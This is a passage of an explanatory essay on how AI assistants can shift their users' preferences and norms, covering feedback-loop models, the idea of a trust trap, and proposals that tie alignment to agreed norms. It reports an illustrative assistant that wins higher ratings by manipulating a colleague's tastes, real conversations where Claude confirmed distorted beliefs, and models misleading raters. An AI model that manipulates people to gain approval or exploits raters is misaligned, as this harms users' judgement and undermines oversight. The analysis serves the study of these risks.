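With the researchers' standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user lags by 40 steps. Without the assistant's influence (α = 0), the lag would be 20 steps, so an assistant that faithfully reflects its user's past values doubles the lag. If the assistant updated five times as fast (λ = 0.5), the lag would be 24 steps.

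The assistant's picture of the user is always 1/λ steps behind them, or 10 steps with the standard settings, however strongly the assistant influences them. The assistant therefore seems to suit the user equally well whether it is holding them back a little or a lot, so they get little warning. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The result depends on what the model leaves out. Its assistant can only pull people towards their own past, so it can only slow their adjustment to new norms, whereas a real one might also introduce them to newer views. The researchers also count keeping up with norms as beneficial, although they acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary.

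Teaching models to track where information comes from could reduce double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this approach in a simulated loop. In each of three rounds, the researchers added one report derived from an AI and up to three human messages that repeated it without new evidence. The training reduced drift and two related errors by 65% to 91% on average. Tracing an opinion to its source would be harder in real conversations, because people often don't know where they picked it up.

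### Is influence always a problem?

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences through interaction, and that institutions shape them deliberately, as when schools teach fairness or public health campaigns discourage smoking. On this view, an AI system that never affects anyone's preferences is neither possible nor desirable.

The DR-MDP formalism supports part of this argument. If mathematics lessons replaced conspiracy theories in the example, Bob would be a reluctant pupil who comes to love the subject, and every number would stay the same. A formula based only on rewards can't distinguish education from manipulation, so a general ban on influence would rule out both.

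Some influence is good, but that doesn't justify selecting influence because it earns approval. A teacher has reasons for teaching mathematics apart from the pupil's later ratings, while the assistant that talks its colleague out of wanting explanations has no such reasons. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose conditions for acceptable change, including that people endorse it on reflection, that it rests on sound knowledge and that it doesn't result from manipulation.

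In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, because they wanted to make their own decisions or were worried about bias. The other 82% didn't necessarily approve.

A developer can at least measure this influence by giving the joking assistant to a random half of the staff and later having both halves judge the same replies. Any difference between the two groups would show how much the assistant had changed people's judgements, but not whether it had improved them.

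### Does it help if people approve afterwards?

People may be glad they changed. Someone who learns to enjoy difficult music has no reason to defer to their earlier taste, and a system that kept them from changing it would have served them badly. Requiring consent in advance doesn't fully solve this problem, because people may not be able to judge an experience before having it.

People's later approval of an influence is weak evidence in its favour if the influence also changed the standards they judge by. The colleague whom the assistant manipulated into preferring jokes now gives it top marks. *Who's in Charge?* describes similar real cases from a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In about 50 cases, users adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and some acted on them. Most of these users kept their new beliefs and expressed no regret.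 Such cases were very rare, and some users may have changed their minds later, because the researchers could see only what they wrote in the same conversation.

One compromise is to count both the original judgement and the new one. Tomašev et al. cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In the colleague's case, suppose the original judgement has weight v and the new one 1 - v. Ten explanations are then worth 10v and ten jokes 20(1 - v), so explaining scores higher only if v is greater than two thirds. We can't tell from the colleague's ratings what v should be, or whether a 2 from the changed colleague represents more satisfaction than a 1 from the original one.

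A person's approval of a change in themselves is more convincing if they still approve after learning how it came about. The developer could tell the colleague that the assistant got higher ratings by making explanations seem tedious, then ask whether they still preferred jokes. A pupil who learns that a teacher set out to make mathematics enjoyable will probably not mind. This test can fail, because someone who has adopted a false belief may reject the explanation along with any other contrary evidence.

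### Agreed norms instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that individual preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They treat preferences as evidence of what matters rather than the final standard, because preferences come from people's values, norms and reasons. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A good assistant, for example, would help people make informed choices and let their values develop, but would not manipulate them.

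Under such a standard, the assistant gains nothing from changing its colleague's taste. If the staff have agreed that it should answer questions properly and not talk people into expecting less, the ten jokes break the rule even if the colleague enjoys them. OpenAI's rule against encouraging emotional reliance works similarly, although OpenAI made the final decision on it rather than its users.

Someone still has to judge whether a system meets the standard, and the system can learn to mislead them too. Williams and colleagues note that this is harder with paid raters than with users, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater and can't exploit that person's weaknesses. The model can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

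People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using standards that people would hypothetically agree on, or letting groups run separate systems if those systems do little harm to others. For example, the staff could have one channel with jokes and one without. Separate systems don't solve the problem when one group's system harms another, and a hypothetical agreement depends heavily on who works out what people would agree to.

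The system can also change norms. If the assistant changes what most of the staff consider acceptable, they may negotiate a different standard next year, so feedback loops could affect that standard as they affect individual opinions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive, and they want AI systems to adapt as norms evolve. Basing the target on norms removes the reward for manipulating one user, but communities still need a way to notice when a system has shifted their standards.

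The staff could record their judgements and reasons before the assistant arrives, and ask colleagues who rarely use it to help with each revision of its rules. The early records would become outdated, and colleagues who avoid the assistant may differ from the rest in other ways. But if the staff who use it most relax a rule that the others want to keep, the staff would have reason to find out why before the developer trains the assistant on the new rule.
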